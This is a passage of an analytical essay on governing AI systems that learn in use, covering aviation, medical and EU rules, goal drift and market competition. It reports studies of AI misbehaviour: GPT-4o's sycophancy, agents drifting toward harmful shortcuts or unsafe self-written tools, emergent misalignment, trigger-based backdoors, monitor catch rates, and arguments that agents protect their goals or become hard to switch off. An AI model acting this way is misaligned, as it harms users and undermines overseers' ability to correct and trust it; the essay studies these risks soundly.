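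EASA says the restriction applies "at this stage", and the rules are still a proposal. A second proposal will connect them to the existing rules for each part of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency was moving toward such specific requirements. EASA has time to reconsider the restriction before the most independent systems arrive. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals before 2035 for systems that go beyond assisting people.

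In June 2026, EASA also released a new concept paper for comment. Its announcement describes new guidance on reinforcement learning and on operations with no human user present (EASA, 2026). The announcement doesn't mention learning in operation, and the guidance need not mean that aircraft could learn in flight, since a developer can use reinforcement learning in a simulator and then freeze the result. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators that September, EASA (2026) included configuration control (tracking exactly which version is in use) among the evidence that regulators should expect.

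### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act restricts learning systems less than Annex 22 or EASA's proposal does. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a change to a high-risk system doesn't count as a "substantial modification", and so needs no new assessment, if the provider defined the change at the initial assessment and included it in the technical documentation.

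CERRE gives the example of a system that ranks job applicants. The provider could state at the first assessment that the system will retrain every month on recent applications, and set a limit on how much its error rates may differ between men and women. A new version that stayed within the plan wouldn't need another assessment. If the provider decided a year later to score applicants' video interviews, the system would probably need a new assessment.

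The Act does not specify how detailed such a plan must be. A plan that says only "the system will learn from new data" could cover almost any change, but one that lists every exact change would leave the system no room to learn. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* considers the FDA's plans the most developed model for filling this gap. It also notes that the EU's medical device rules have no direct equivalent of the Act's "substantial modification". A change planned well enough to satisfy the Act might therefore still need approval under the device rules.

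The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its obligations apply in stages. The original timetable set August 2, 2026, for high-risk uses such as hiring, and August 2, 2027, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Under either timetable, providers have had little or no experience with the exception, so it is unclear how much learning it will allow in practice.

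Most business software is not high-risk under the Act. The high-risk list includes setting prices for life and health insurance, but not deciding claims for spoiled food, so the insurer could probably let its claims agent modify itself without a new assessment under these rules.

### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act would require the US government to approve the most advanced general-purpose models before anyone can use them, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Two other proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, would let the government block dangerous models. None of the three was law as of December 4, 2026.

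Approval before release suits a model that doesn't change afterward. But Wilf-Townsend points out that a model that learns in use could gain dangerous abilities after an audit, or lose the safeguards its developer installed. Each customer's copy could also develop differently, so there might be as many models as users. Laws such as California's SB 53 apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, so regulators relying on them would have trouble identifying models that became more capable later.

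An approval law would therefore have to define what counts as a new model. If every change to the weights needed approval, nobody could sell a model that updated itself after each task. But a developer could get a model with modest capabilities approved and let it become more capable by learning from its customers if no later change needed approval. Wilf-Townsend suggests that regulators might restrict how developers let their models change, or monitor individual copies, although monitoring could invade users' privacy.

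Approval would also delay ordinary updates and make them less frequent. By the earlier formula, a review that made each update four times as expensive would double the best interval between updates.

### What would buyers choose without the rules?

The best evidence of what buyers prefer comes from the choices that the rules leave open.

| Rule | Status | Learning in use | What businesses can still choose |
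|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plans | In use, optional | Each change has to follow the plan and pass its tests | Whether to write a plan, file an application for each change, or leave the device alone |
| Annex 22 | Draft | Barred from critical uses | Whether to use learning models for less critical work |
| SR 26-2 | In effect, not enforceable | Not barred | How often to change a model, and most controls on AI agents |
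| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Barred from certified environments | How often to retrain on the ground |
| EU AI Act | In force, applies in stages | Possible within changes planned at the first assessment | How much change to plan for, and nearly everything outside high-risk uses |

The best comparison would be between uses that a rule covers and uses that it doesn't, within the same business. If Annex 22 took effect as drafted, a drug company that inspected vials with a frozen model could still forecast its box orders with one that learns in use. If the company froze the forecasting model too, it would probably have its own reasons to value stability. If it chose learning systems wherever the rules allowed them, the rules would be suppressing demand for them elsewhere.

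Even this comparison could overstate the preference for stability, because a rule for a few critical uses can affect purchases far beyond them. The company's staff would already have procedures for frozen models, and a vendor might not want to build separate products for critical and other work.

Rules can also require more stability than buyers would pay for, because patients and passengers bear much of the harm when a system fails. Suppose a self-modifying system would save a hospital $100,000 a year but cause $150,000 of expected harm to patients, of which the hospital would have to pay $40,000. The hospital would gain $60,000, so it would buy the system if the rules allowed it, leaving patients with $110,000 of uncompensated harm. Liability gives deployers enough reason to prefer stability only when they pay for all the damage.

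Elsewhere, the rules may mostly require what careful buyers want anyway. An airline would want to know which version of a system it was flying even if EASA didn't require it. Some of the pressure for strict rules also comes from the systems' users. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that AI on aircraft should meet the same certification standards as any other system in civil aviation.

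Regulation can even make buyers more willing to accept change. A small hospital may be unable to tell whether a retrained diagnostic model is better than the old one. Without FDA review, it might keep the old model, but it may install the update if the FDA has approved the plan for it.

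## Whether learning in use changes what a system aims at

A hospital can trust an approved update to diagnostic software partly because the software has the simple aim of telling sick patients from healthy ones. An update might make it better or worse at this but is unlikely to change its aim. An agent with a broader job could change its aim as it learns from experience. A claims agent, for example, might learn to seek high ratings or quick decisions instead of the right payment, and tests that measure only its accuracy on old claims might not reveal the change.

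### Would an agent protect its goals?

According to one long-standing argument, a capable agent would itself prevent changes to what it aims at. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argues that almost all advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, illustrate this with an AI that makes paper clips and considers switching to thumbtacks. Its only standard is the number of paper clips, and by that standard switching is a terrible idea. The chess-playing agent that Everitt and colleagues describe leaves its scoring bug alone for the same reason.

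Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an agent that protects its goals might even decline to improve itself. Training rewards behavior, and a system can learn a goal that was only correlated with the reward. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, although the extra keys were useless.

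Salib imagines a paper-clip AI that has learned to value bending metal. If it retrained itself, the new version might discover that casting clips is faster and come to value casting instead. It would then make more paper clips but fail by the old version's goals. The AI couldn't simply copy its real goals into the new version, because they are spread across weights that neither it nor anyone else can interpret.

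Whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognizing that this could change its goals, and making sure that an improved version keeps the same goals. Salib expects it to recognize the risk first and learn to preserve its goals last, so AI progress might pause at roughly human level. But some improvements, such as faster chips, carry little risk of changing an AI's goals, and today's developers retrain their models whether or not the models would choose it. A claims agent that rewrites its own checklist may also be unable to recognize that the edit could change its aims, and by Salib's account such a system would go ahead with the edit.

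Miller and colleagues describe a case in which an agent gains by changing its goals. Suppose an agent values Alice's cooperation at 10 and promises her in return a reward that it values at 3. Once she has cooperated, the agent would do better to keep the reward. Alice foresees this and refuses, so the agent gets nothing. If the agent visibly changes its goals so that it counts breaking a promise as a loss of more than 3, Alice cooperates and the agent gains 7 by its original goals.

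This works only if the agent cares how others treat it and they can see at least part of its goals. Omohundro had already noted the exception for threats. Miller and colleagues go further and suggest that in extreme competition, agents might give up nearly all their original goals for ones that help them survive. In ordinary business, though, a contract or a reputation for honesty can make a promise believable without changing anyone's goals.

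These arguments assume an agent with a definite final goal that everything else about it serves. The blogger nostalgebraist questioned that assumption in a 2022 essay, *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* People are intelligent, yet they revise what they care about as they think and learn. The usual reply is that an agent that noticed its goals shifting would have reason, by its current goals, to stop the shift, so systems might end up with fixed goals even if they didn't start with them. Another reply is that an agent with stable goals can carry out longer plans than one whose goals keep changing.

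Both replies apply only to an agent that can recognize and protect its own goals. The claims agent's aims lie partly in a text file and partly in habits stored in its weights, and no built-in mechanism protects both. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether its aims would survive a year of learning.

### How ChatGPT learned to flatter

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT much more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

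OpenAI trains its models with a reward that combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and consistent with OpenAI's written rules. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

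Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users give them 0.5 and 0.9. If user feedback has weight $w$ in the total reward, training favors honesty only if

$$0.8(1-w) + 0.5w > 0.6(1-w) + 0.9w$$

which means $w < 1/3$. If $w$ starts at 0.2, a change that adds 0.1 is harmless, and so is a second change of the same size on its own. Together they bring $w$ to 0.4, and training starts to reward flattery.

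The new model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the tests before launch specifically measured sycophancy. The user trial relied on ratings and preferences, much like the feedback that had helped cause the sycophancy, so the trial was unlikely to reveal it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the trial users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

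The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had enough evidence to act, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the company had far more evidence after a weekend than a single insurer would have.

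*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* also attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how someone felt about an answer at the time, which may have little to do with whether the advice helped them. The insurer would have a similar problem if it rewarded its agent for customers' ratings on the day of the decision.

OpenAI, not GPT-4o itself, trained and tested the update, as the middle view recommends, but the model still began to pursue approval at the expense of honesty. Composer's habit of putting off risky edits also came from a badly chosen reward. OpenAI and Cursor were able to fix these problems because they controlled the updates. OpenAI also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliable behavior as reasons to block a launch, and its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits that policy.

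### What agents learn when nobody checks

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that change through their weights, memory, tools or workflow (how a system divides up and combines its work). They found less safe behavior with all four kinds of change.

To study changes to weights, the researchers tested models that had trained themselves on tasks the models had invented. Every model became less safe, even though its training material contained nothing explicitly harmful. The researchers checked two models every 10 steps and found that safety declined gradually over 200 steps. Another model, which had trained itself to operate a computer, stopped avoiding phishing sites.

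The memory experiment used a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, which worked through three rounds of software problems and recorded useful strategies. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this and 54.4% with its notes. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

A drop in refusals could mean that an agent has lost a skill, as in catastrophic forgetting, without acquiring a new aim. A simulated customer-service agent gives a clearer example of goal drift. It behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned that refunds earn high ratings. By round 60 its safety had dropped sharply. A claims agent could learn the same association from a single grateful customer.

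Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a history in which some shortcut had earned good feedback. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the shortcut against someone's interests in more than 60% of cases. None did so without the histories. Because the researchers designed the histories to mislead, the result shows how easily a bad lesson can influence a model, but not how often an agent would learn one.

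In the test of tools, an agent first did a harmless task, for which it could write a reusable tool, and then a similar task with a hidden danger. For example, it might unpack an ordinary archive and then one rigged to overwrite system files. Across eight models, the second task went wrong in 65.5% of cases on average. Not all of these failures are due to learning, because a model that writes new code for every task can also write insecure code.

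For workflow, the researchers used a program that searches for better ways to organize coding work. The program selected a workflow that produces three answers and chooses among them. Refusals of harmful requests then fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the final step tended to choose detailed answers, and a working attack is more detailed than a harmless imitation. Adding an instruction to consider safety at that step raised refusals only to 13.1%.

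Simple remedies helped the other agents too, but didn't solve the problem. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%.

### Harmless experience, harmful habits

Later experiments separated the effect of experience from other causes. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let seven models with frozen weights collect notes from harmless tasks on websites and in a simulated household, then gave them harmful requests. All seven became less safe on all three sets of tests.

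To check whether longer instructions alone could explain this, the researchers replaced the notes with other text of the same length. The table shows how often agents carried out harmful requests in a web browser.

| Model | Before learning | With notes from harmless tasks | With other text of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
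| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

So the content of the notes caused most of the increase. Notes from successful work cover how to get things done but rarely when to refuse. Similarly, an insurer that stored only the claims it paid smoothly would teach its agent to pay claims.

Part of the increase reflects greater competence, though. In the household tests, 39% of the cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 became unsafe arose mainly because the notes had corrected its output format, which let it complete harmful tasks it used to fail. That doesn't require any change in its aims. *TAME* (2026) also found a less uniform pattern, with trustworthiness declining in some fields and fluctuating in others.

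*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) let personal-assistant agents edit their own instructions, memory procedures or tools. In the main comparison, the agents that edited themselves completed 47.2% of later tasks, compared with 35.7% for copies that did not. But the self-edited agents behaved unsafely in 43.9% of those tasks, while the unchanged copies never did.

The second comparison is weaker evidence against the changed agents than it looks, because the researchers kept revising the tasks to find ones in which the changed agent failed and the unchanged one did not. Across all versions of the tasks, the changed agents failed 1,105 times in 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unchanged ones 833 times (24%). Even that gap may be too large, because the researchers were looking for failures caused by self-modification.

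Tools were the riskiest thing to edit. One agent wrote a tool that removed private details only when asked to. An insurer's agent could write such a tool for internal reports, where the details are needed, and later use it to send a repair firm files that still contain them.

### Narrow training, broad misbehavior

Training on one task can change behavior that seems unrelated to it. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning about it. They then asked the model unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some that gave violent advice or asserted that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. After the same training,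 the newer GPT-4.1 gave them about half the time.

Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent matters, and that the model learns to act like an assistant that harms its users, even in other situations. If that is right, a claims agent trained on thousands of unfair rejections might also learn to act harmfully in other situations.

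The effect is less common than those figures suggest. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. They also note that the 20% figure came from eight selected questions, and that the rate was 6% on a broader set of 48. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect highly sensitive to seemingly minor features of the training data.

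Researchers disagree about whether a developer can avoid the problem by stopping training early. In a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, Betley and colleagues found that the coding skill and the misbehavior developed too closely together for early stopping to work. Schreiber and Goldstein compared training on insecure and secure code in many more models and found that the broad misbehavior usually appeared after a model had learned most of the task. Stopping just before it appeared preserved 93% of the skill on average.

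But someone has to test for misbehavior during training to know when to stop. A claims agent that kept training on the same kind of correction long after learning it would have no natural stopping point.

A few bad examples among many good ones are probably less dangerous. Betley and colleagues cite an experiment in which at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure to cause the effect. They also report that further training on a smaller number of good examples greatly reduced the effect, even when the good examples came from a different field.

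### Could a deployer catch it in time?

A deployer could look for large changes with a small set of test cases. Suppose the insurer keeps ten false claims that its agent has always rejected, and reruns them every night with the agent's current notes and weights. If the agent starts paying 30% of such claims, there is a 97% chance ($1 - 0.7^{10}$) that it pays at least one of the ten, so the insurer would probably discover the problem within about a day of bad decisions. If the agent paid only 1% of them, the chance of detecting the change on any one night would be less than 10%.

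Such tests also catch only problems someone has thought of. OpenAI had far more tests than an insurer could write, but none for sycophancy. Betley and colleagues trained models that misbehaved only when a message contained a particular trigger, and ordinary test cases would miss that misbehavior.

Inspecting the training data may not help either. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers trained a model on number sequences written by a misaligned model. Misalignment could pass to the new model even after they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A supervisor who read those sequences would have found nothing to object to. Signals inside the model don't yet give dependable warning. Those that *An Emergent Mirage* tracked during training did not reliably predict when misbehavior would begin.

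Das and colleagues had more success monitoring the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Their monitor stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs (70.9%) and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones (9.7%). Suppose 10 of the insurer's 1,000 daily decisions were harmful. At those rates, the monitor would catch about seven of them, and staff would also have to review about 96 safe decisions. That might be worth the extra work, though about three harmful decisions a day would still get through.

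The monitor did worst with tools, where it stopped only 54.8% of harmful outputs, because the model's reasoning can look fine when the fault is in the tool's code. The monitor also needs access to that reasoning. The researchers excluded Grok 4.3 from this analysis because its full reasoning is encrypted.

The insurer could also borrow their idea of comparing a changed agent with an unchanged copy. If it ran both on every claim and they disagreed on 3% of them, staff would have 30 decisions a day to check. Running both would roughly double the cost of running the agent, but it could reveal a change nobody had thought to test for. Some disagreements would arise because the changed agent had improved, so a person would have to judge which agent was right.

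### Are fixed instructions enough?

A deployer can prevent an agent from editing its written goal, but the agent may still stop following that goal. OpenAI's written rules discouraged sycophancy throughout the GPT-4o episode. The company concluded that "stating our goals isn't enough on its own" and that it needed strong tests of whether its models followed those goals.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), who introduced the stock-trading test of goal drift in *Technical Report*, compared a plain statement of the goal with one that called it the agent's "one and only goal". The stronger wording significantly reduced drift in all four models they tested, but every model still drifted to some degree. The best performer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest test.

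Menon and colleagues had an agent maximize profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its standing instructions to tell it to minimize emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, apparently because their earlier decisions were still in the context. An insurer that corrected its agent's instructions might therefore also have to clear the agent's history.

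A simple test of obedience may not identify which models will keep to a goal. When Menon and colleagues gave agents a user message that contradicted their standing instructions, Qwen3-235B followed the instructions more often than any other model except GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini. Yet Qwen3-235B was among the models that drifted after taking over another agent's work.

### Frozen models misbehave too

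Freezing an agent preserves its existing faults. Before any learning, the models that Zhao and colleagues tested carried out between 16% and 65% of harmful requests, depending on the model and the test. In the broader comparison by Das and colleagues, the unchanged agents had three-quarters as many failures as the self-modifying ones. A deployer that avoided learning systems for safety would therefore still need most of the same safeguards.

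Learning can also correct faults. When Zhao and colleagues let agents store examples of refusing harmful requests, the agents behaved unsafely less often but also began to refuse harmless requests. For the insurer, this might mean fewer payments on false claims but more honest customers waiting for a person to review their claims.

Das and colleagues found possible improvements as well as damage. In 514 of the task versions they tried, only the self-modifying agent behaved unsafely, but in 242 only the unchanged agent did. Some of those differences must be due to chance, since agents don't act the same way every time. A deployer that could keep the good edits and reject the bad ones might end up with a safer agent than it started with.

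## Whether competition rewards what buyers want

Buyers' preferences decide which systems spread only if the buyers who act on them stay in business. An insurer might prefer the safer agent, but if a riskier one settles claims faster and more cheaply, a rival that uses it can cut premiums and take business. The careful insurer may then have to copy the rival or shrink.

### Selection without biology

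Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition will shape AI systems much as natural selection shapes animals, even if their developers intend something else. Natural selection requires that members of a population differ, that later members resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions, because developers sell many different models and build new ones out of old ones, and businesses drop models that do badly.

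Hendrycks points out that the Price equation, the standard formula for how the average of a trait changes in a population, contains nothing about genes. If $z$ is the trait, $w$ is the number of copies that each member leaves, and bars mark averages, the change is

$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

The first term is positive if members with more of the trait spread faster. The second term is the change in the trait between each member and its later copies.

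The second term is zero for frozen agents, but for self-modifying ones it can undo the effect of buyers' choices. Suppose two claims agents start with equal shares of the market, and one wrongly rejects 10% of doubtful claims while the other wrongly rejects 20%, for an average of 15%. Insurers prefer the first agent, and a year later its share has grown to 60%, which lowers the average to 14%. But if what both agents learned from their work also raised their wrongful rejection rates by three percentage points, the average would be 17%. Claimants would be worse off even though most buyers had chosen the fairer agent.

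Hendrycks expects problems with the first term too. A company that tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law gives it more options than one that tells its agent never to break the law, so the less scrupulous agent will generally do better. He also expects agents to spread if they only appear useful or are hard to switch off. An insurer might keep a claims agent after a bad year, for example, because the agent had become part of its payments, records and customer service, and replacing it would halt the business. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, meaning that they help a system spread at others' expense, whether or not it intends to.

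Human checks may disappear in the same way. Staff review an agent's work carefully at first, but after months without a correction, the company can save money by ending these reviews. Hendrycks also warns that systems which adapt after release could change thousands of times an hour without supervision and pick up behavior nobody tested.

The best historical evidence for this view is the move to deep learning. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Deep learning replaced such programs because it performed better, although it is much harder to understand. So developers and buyers have already given up one safety property, transparency, for performance. This is weaker evidence that they will give up stability, because a model can be both opaque and frozen, as most models on the market are.

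### Wolves or dogs?

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet the three conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the conditions too, and many breeds are gentle and obedient because people kept aggressive dogs from breeding. The outcome depends on who picks the next generation and by what standard. People decided to build and release GPT-5; it did not arise from GPT-4 outcompeting other models in the wild.

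AI development also differs from evolution in the wild because companies borrow ideas from competitors and sometimes redesign a product from scratch, whereas animals inherit small changes from their parents. Engineers can also partly foresee what a change will do. These differences make the process less like blind selection, although Boudry and Friederich concede that developers understand their models poorly. Breeders likewise knew nothing about DNA for centuries, and their crops sometimes turned poisonous, but they could still select for the traits they wanted.

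Competition doesn't have to make a technology more dangerous, either. Air travel became much safer while airlines competed for customers, because passengers cared about safety and regulators insisted on it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures at the airline, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy.

But aviation is a favorable comparison, because everyone hears about a plane crash. A customer whose honest claim an agent has rejected may never learn that the agent was at fault, and other customers certainly won't. Boudry and Friederich themselves say safety depends on what consumers want, regulation and liability. They also stress that "domesticated" does not mean safe, since people have bred some dogs to fight.

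People can also select for traits they don't want. Darwin described "unconscious selection", in which breeders changed a species without planning to, by favoring certain animals. ChatGPT's users did something similar in 2025, when their thumbs-up ratings helped make GPT-4o too flattering.

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. Similarly, an insurer decides whether to keep a self-modifying claims agent for another year, but the agent determines what next week's version will be like. Tested updates give people control over both, so the domestication argument applies best to developers that sell such updates.

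### The price of keeping a goal

Can an agent with fixed goals keep up with a rival's agent that will do anything that works? The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed a much broader form of this question in his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, which was mainly about the very long-term future.

The optimistic answer is the strategy-stealing assumption, named by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. This is the idea that an agent with good goals can copy whatever a ruthless rival does to gain money and power, and behave differently only when it uses them. If that is true, an agent's goals don't put it at a disadvantage.

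Carlsmith doubts that agents can always match a rival by copying its strategy. Some have goals that forbid lying or cheating, so they can't copy a rival that lies and cheats. Others lose time by thinking harder about whether a plan is right. The worst rivals would be "locust-like" ones that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Unlike most agents, which want resources for some further purpose, these rivals wouldn't regret wasting them.

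How much fixed goals disadvantage a claims agent depends on which strategies they forbid. If a rival's agent learns to read repair invoices faster, a fixed-goal agent can learn the same thing. But if the rival's agent discovers that vague rejection letters discourage appeals, an agent whose goal is to pay valid claims can't use them, and its owner forgoes the savings. The disadvantage is therefore greater where most of the profit comes from treating customers badly than where it comes from doing the work well.

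Carlsmith separates this problem from races that all the competitors would like to stop. Two insurers might both want to test new agents for 90 days but launch after 30 because each fears the other will. An industry agreement or a rule would help both. An agreement won't stop a competitor that gains from the race and doesn't mind the harm, so someone has to restrain it. A ban on misleading letters would restrain the claims agents. At the scale of civilizations, Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need a good deal of restraint on competition, but he finds the prospect frightening because the powers needed to restrain it could also bring tyranny or stagnation.

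An agent may need to work to preserve its goals even if they don't stop it from doing anything useful. In principle, it could act like its most competitive rival now and pursue its own goals later, in which case competition would not affect which goals survive. But this works only if the agent's later versions still have the same goals, which takes effort to ensure. An agent that doesn't care what its successors want can avoid that effort and change itself more freely. However, an agent that changes too freely leaves few successors like itself, so competition might favor fairly stable goals over perfectly fixed ones.

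A small recurring cost can put a developer far behind over time. Suppose two developers start at the same size and grow by investing in research. The first grows 30% a year. The second spends part of its research budget checking that each new version has kept its goals, and grows 27%. After 10 years it is 79% as large as the first, and after 30 years it is half as large. The second developer wouldn't keep falling behind if the checks were a one-time expense, or if customers paid enough extra for checked models.

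The checks may also prevent disasters, which that example ignores.

### One percent a month against a rare disaster

Suppose that letting its agent learn in use adds 1% a month to an insurer's customers, but that each month also carries a probability $q$ of a failure that drives half of them away. A rival with a frozen agent stays the same size. Because gains and losses multiply over time, the insurer's long-run growth per month is the average of their logarithms:

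$$g = \ln 1.01 + q\ln 0.5 \approx 0.00995 - 0.693q$$

Learning pays only if this is positive, which means

$$q < \frac{0.00995}{0.693} \approx 1.4\%$$

That is one failure every 70 months, or nearly six years. If failures come more often than that, the insurer would do better in the long run with the frozen agent.

At a failure rate of 1.7% a month, learning is not worth the risk, but competition might take a long time to show this. About two-thirds of the insurers that chose learning would get through the first two years without a failure, and they would have 27% more customers than when they started. Rivals and investors could easily conclude that learning works.

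After ten years, an insurer with no failures would have 3.3 times its original number of customers. With one failure it would have 1.65 times as many, and with two it would have 0.83 times as many. If the chance of failure is 1.7% a month, about 39% of insurers would have at most one failure and would have grown, while the rest would have shrunk. Yet if many insurers used learning systems and failed independently, together they would have about 18% more customers than before, because those with few failures would grow so much. Learning systems would then gain market share even though most of the firms using them had lost customers.

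This result depends on the insurers' failures being independent. If they all rented one learning model and it failed them all in the same month, no insurer would be spared to make up for the rest, and the whole group would probably shrink. When failures are independent, the group's total breaks even at a failure rate of about 2% a month. With a shared model, the total rises and falls like a single insurer's, so its long-run growth turns negative at a failure rate of 1.4% a month.

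The gain from learning may also shrink over time. In several of the experiments described above, most of the improvement came early. If the monthly gain fell from 1% to 0.25%, the acceptable failure rate would fall to about 0.36% a month, or one failure in 23 years. An insurer might therefore do best to let its agent learn for a year, then either freeze it or accept only tested updates.

### When other people pay for the failure

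The calculation assumes that the insurer suffers all the damage from a failure. In practice, customers bear some of it, as patients did in the hospital example. Someone whose claim the agent wrongly rejects may never complain, so the insurer keeps a customer it would otherwise have lost.

Suppose a failure still does as much damage as losing half the customers, but the insurer bears only a share $s$ of it. It loses a fraction $s/2$ of its customers, and learning pays for the insurer if

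$$q < \frac{\ln 1.01}{-\ln(1 - s/2)}$$

| Share of the damage the insurer bears | Customers it loses in a failure | Learning pays if monthly failures are below |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 1.4% |
| Half | 25% | 3.5% |
| One-fifth | 10% | 9.4% |

An insurer that bears a fifth of the damage can profit from an agent that fails almost once a year, but it would reject the same agent if it had to pay for all the damage. When an agent is profitable only because others bear part of the damage, competition rewards the insurer for choosing it, even though that choice makes people worse off overall, and a more careful rival loses ground.

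Compensation rules can close this gap by making $s$ larger, and so can publicity, if customers leave when they hear about a failure. But a company can't pay more than it has. If one failure could destroy the insurer, its long-run growth would be negative however much it gained each month, since $\ln 0$ is minus infinity. Its owners might take the risk anyway, because limited liability limits their loss to what they invested, and unpaid claimants bear the rest.

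The developer's threshold may differ from the insurer's. If a failure cost two insurers half their business each, a developer with 100 insurers as customers might lose those two. That would be a 2% loss for the developer, which could tolerate one such failure every two months. Buyers that wanted more stability would have to write it into their contracts.

### Inside the developer, customers don't choose

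Drexler's separation between development and use makes the product stable, but the fastest changes still happen in development, where customers have the least influence. An insurer can insist on a frozen snapshot of a model, but it can't choose which AI systems wrote the training code or generated the training data for it.

*When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports on an expert workshop held in July 2025 at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Some observers saw the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation was coming, which could speed up progress and make AI harder for people to understand and control. Others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

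Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research and development. AI was automating some parts, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google credited Argon's unusually good results to more computing power and organizational investment.

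On November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps researchers design, train and debug its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. It also reports that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own and said that people would keep overseeing it.

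Both accounts could be accurate. Suppose writing code takes up a tenth of the time needed to develop a new model, and AI makes that part ten times as fast. The project would take only 9% less time, because the training runs, experiments and safety tests would take as long as before. Engineers would notice an enormous change in their work, but the company's overall progress would hardly speed up. AI could also help a lab turn one advance into four products quickly without making the next advance come sooner. The situation may also have changed after October, since three of the four models came out after Argon. Each account also suits its setting, since a company has reason to be careful about claiming acceleration in a safety report, and its head has reason to emphasize it in a newspaper interview.

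Neither account describes a system that modifies itself without approval. But if people steer or contribute to 88% of code changes, the other 12% are made without their direction or contributions. Some of those changes may be trivial, and people may still review them before use, so the 12% figure doesn't measure how much AI approves by itself. A better measure would be how often an AI system's change reaches a training run before a person checks it.

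Buyers may encourage this internal use of AI even if they would refuse a self-modifying product. As the executive survey showed, many businesses move to a new model within weeks. This rewards the developer with the newest model, which gives every developer a reason to automate its research. The same insurer could demand a frozen claims agent and still help pay for a less supervised way of building models by always moving to the best new release.

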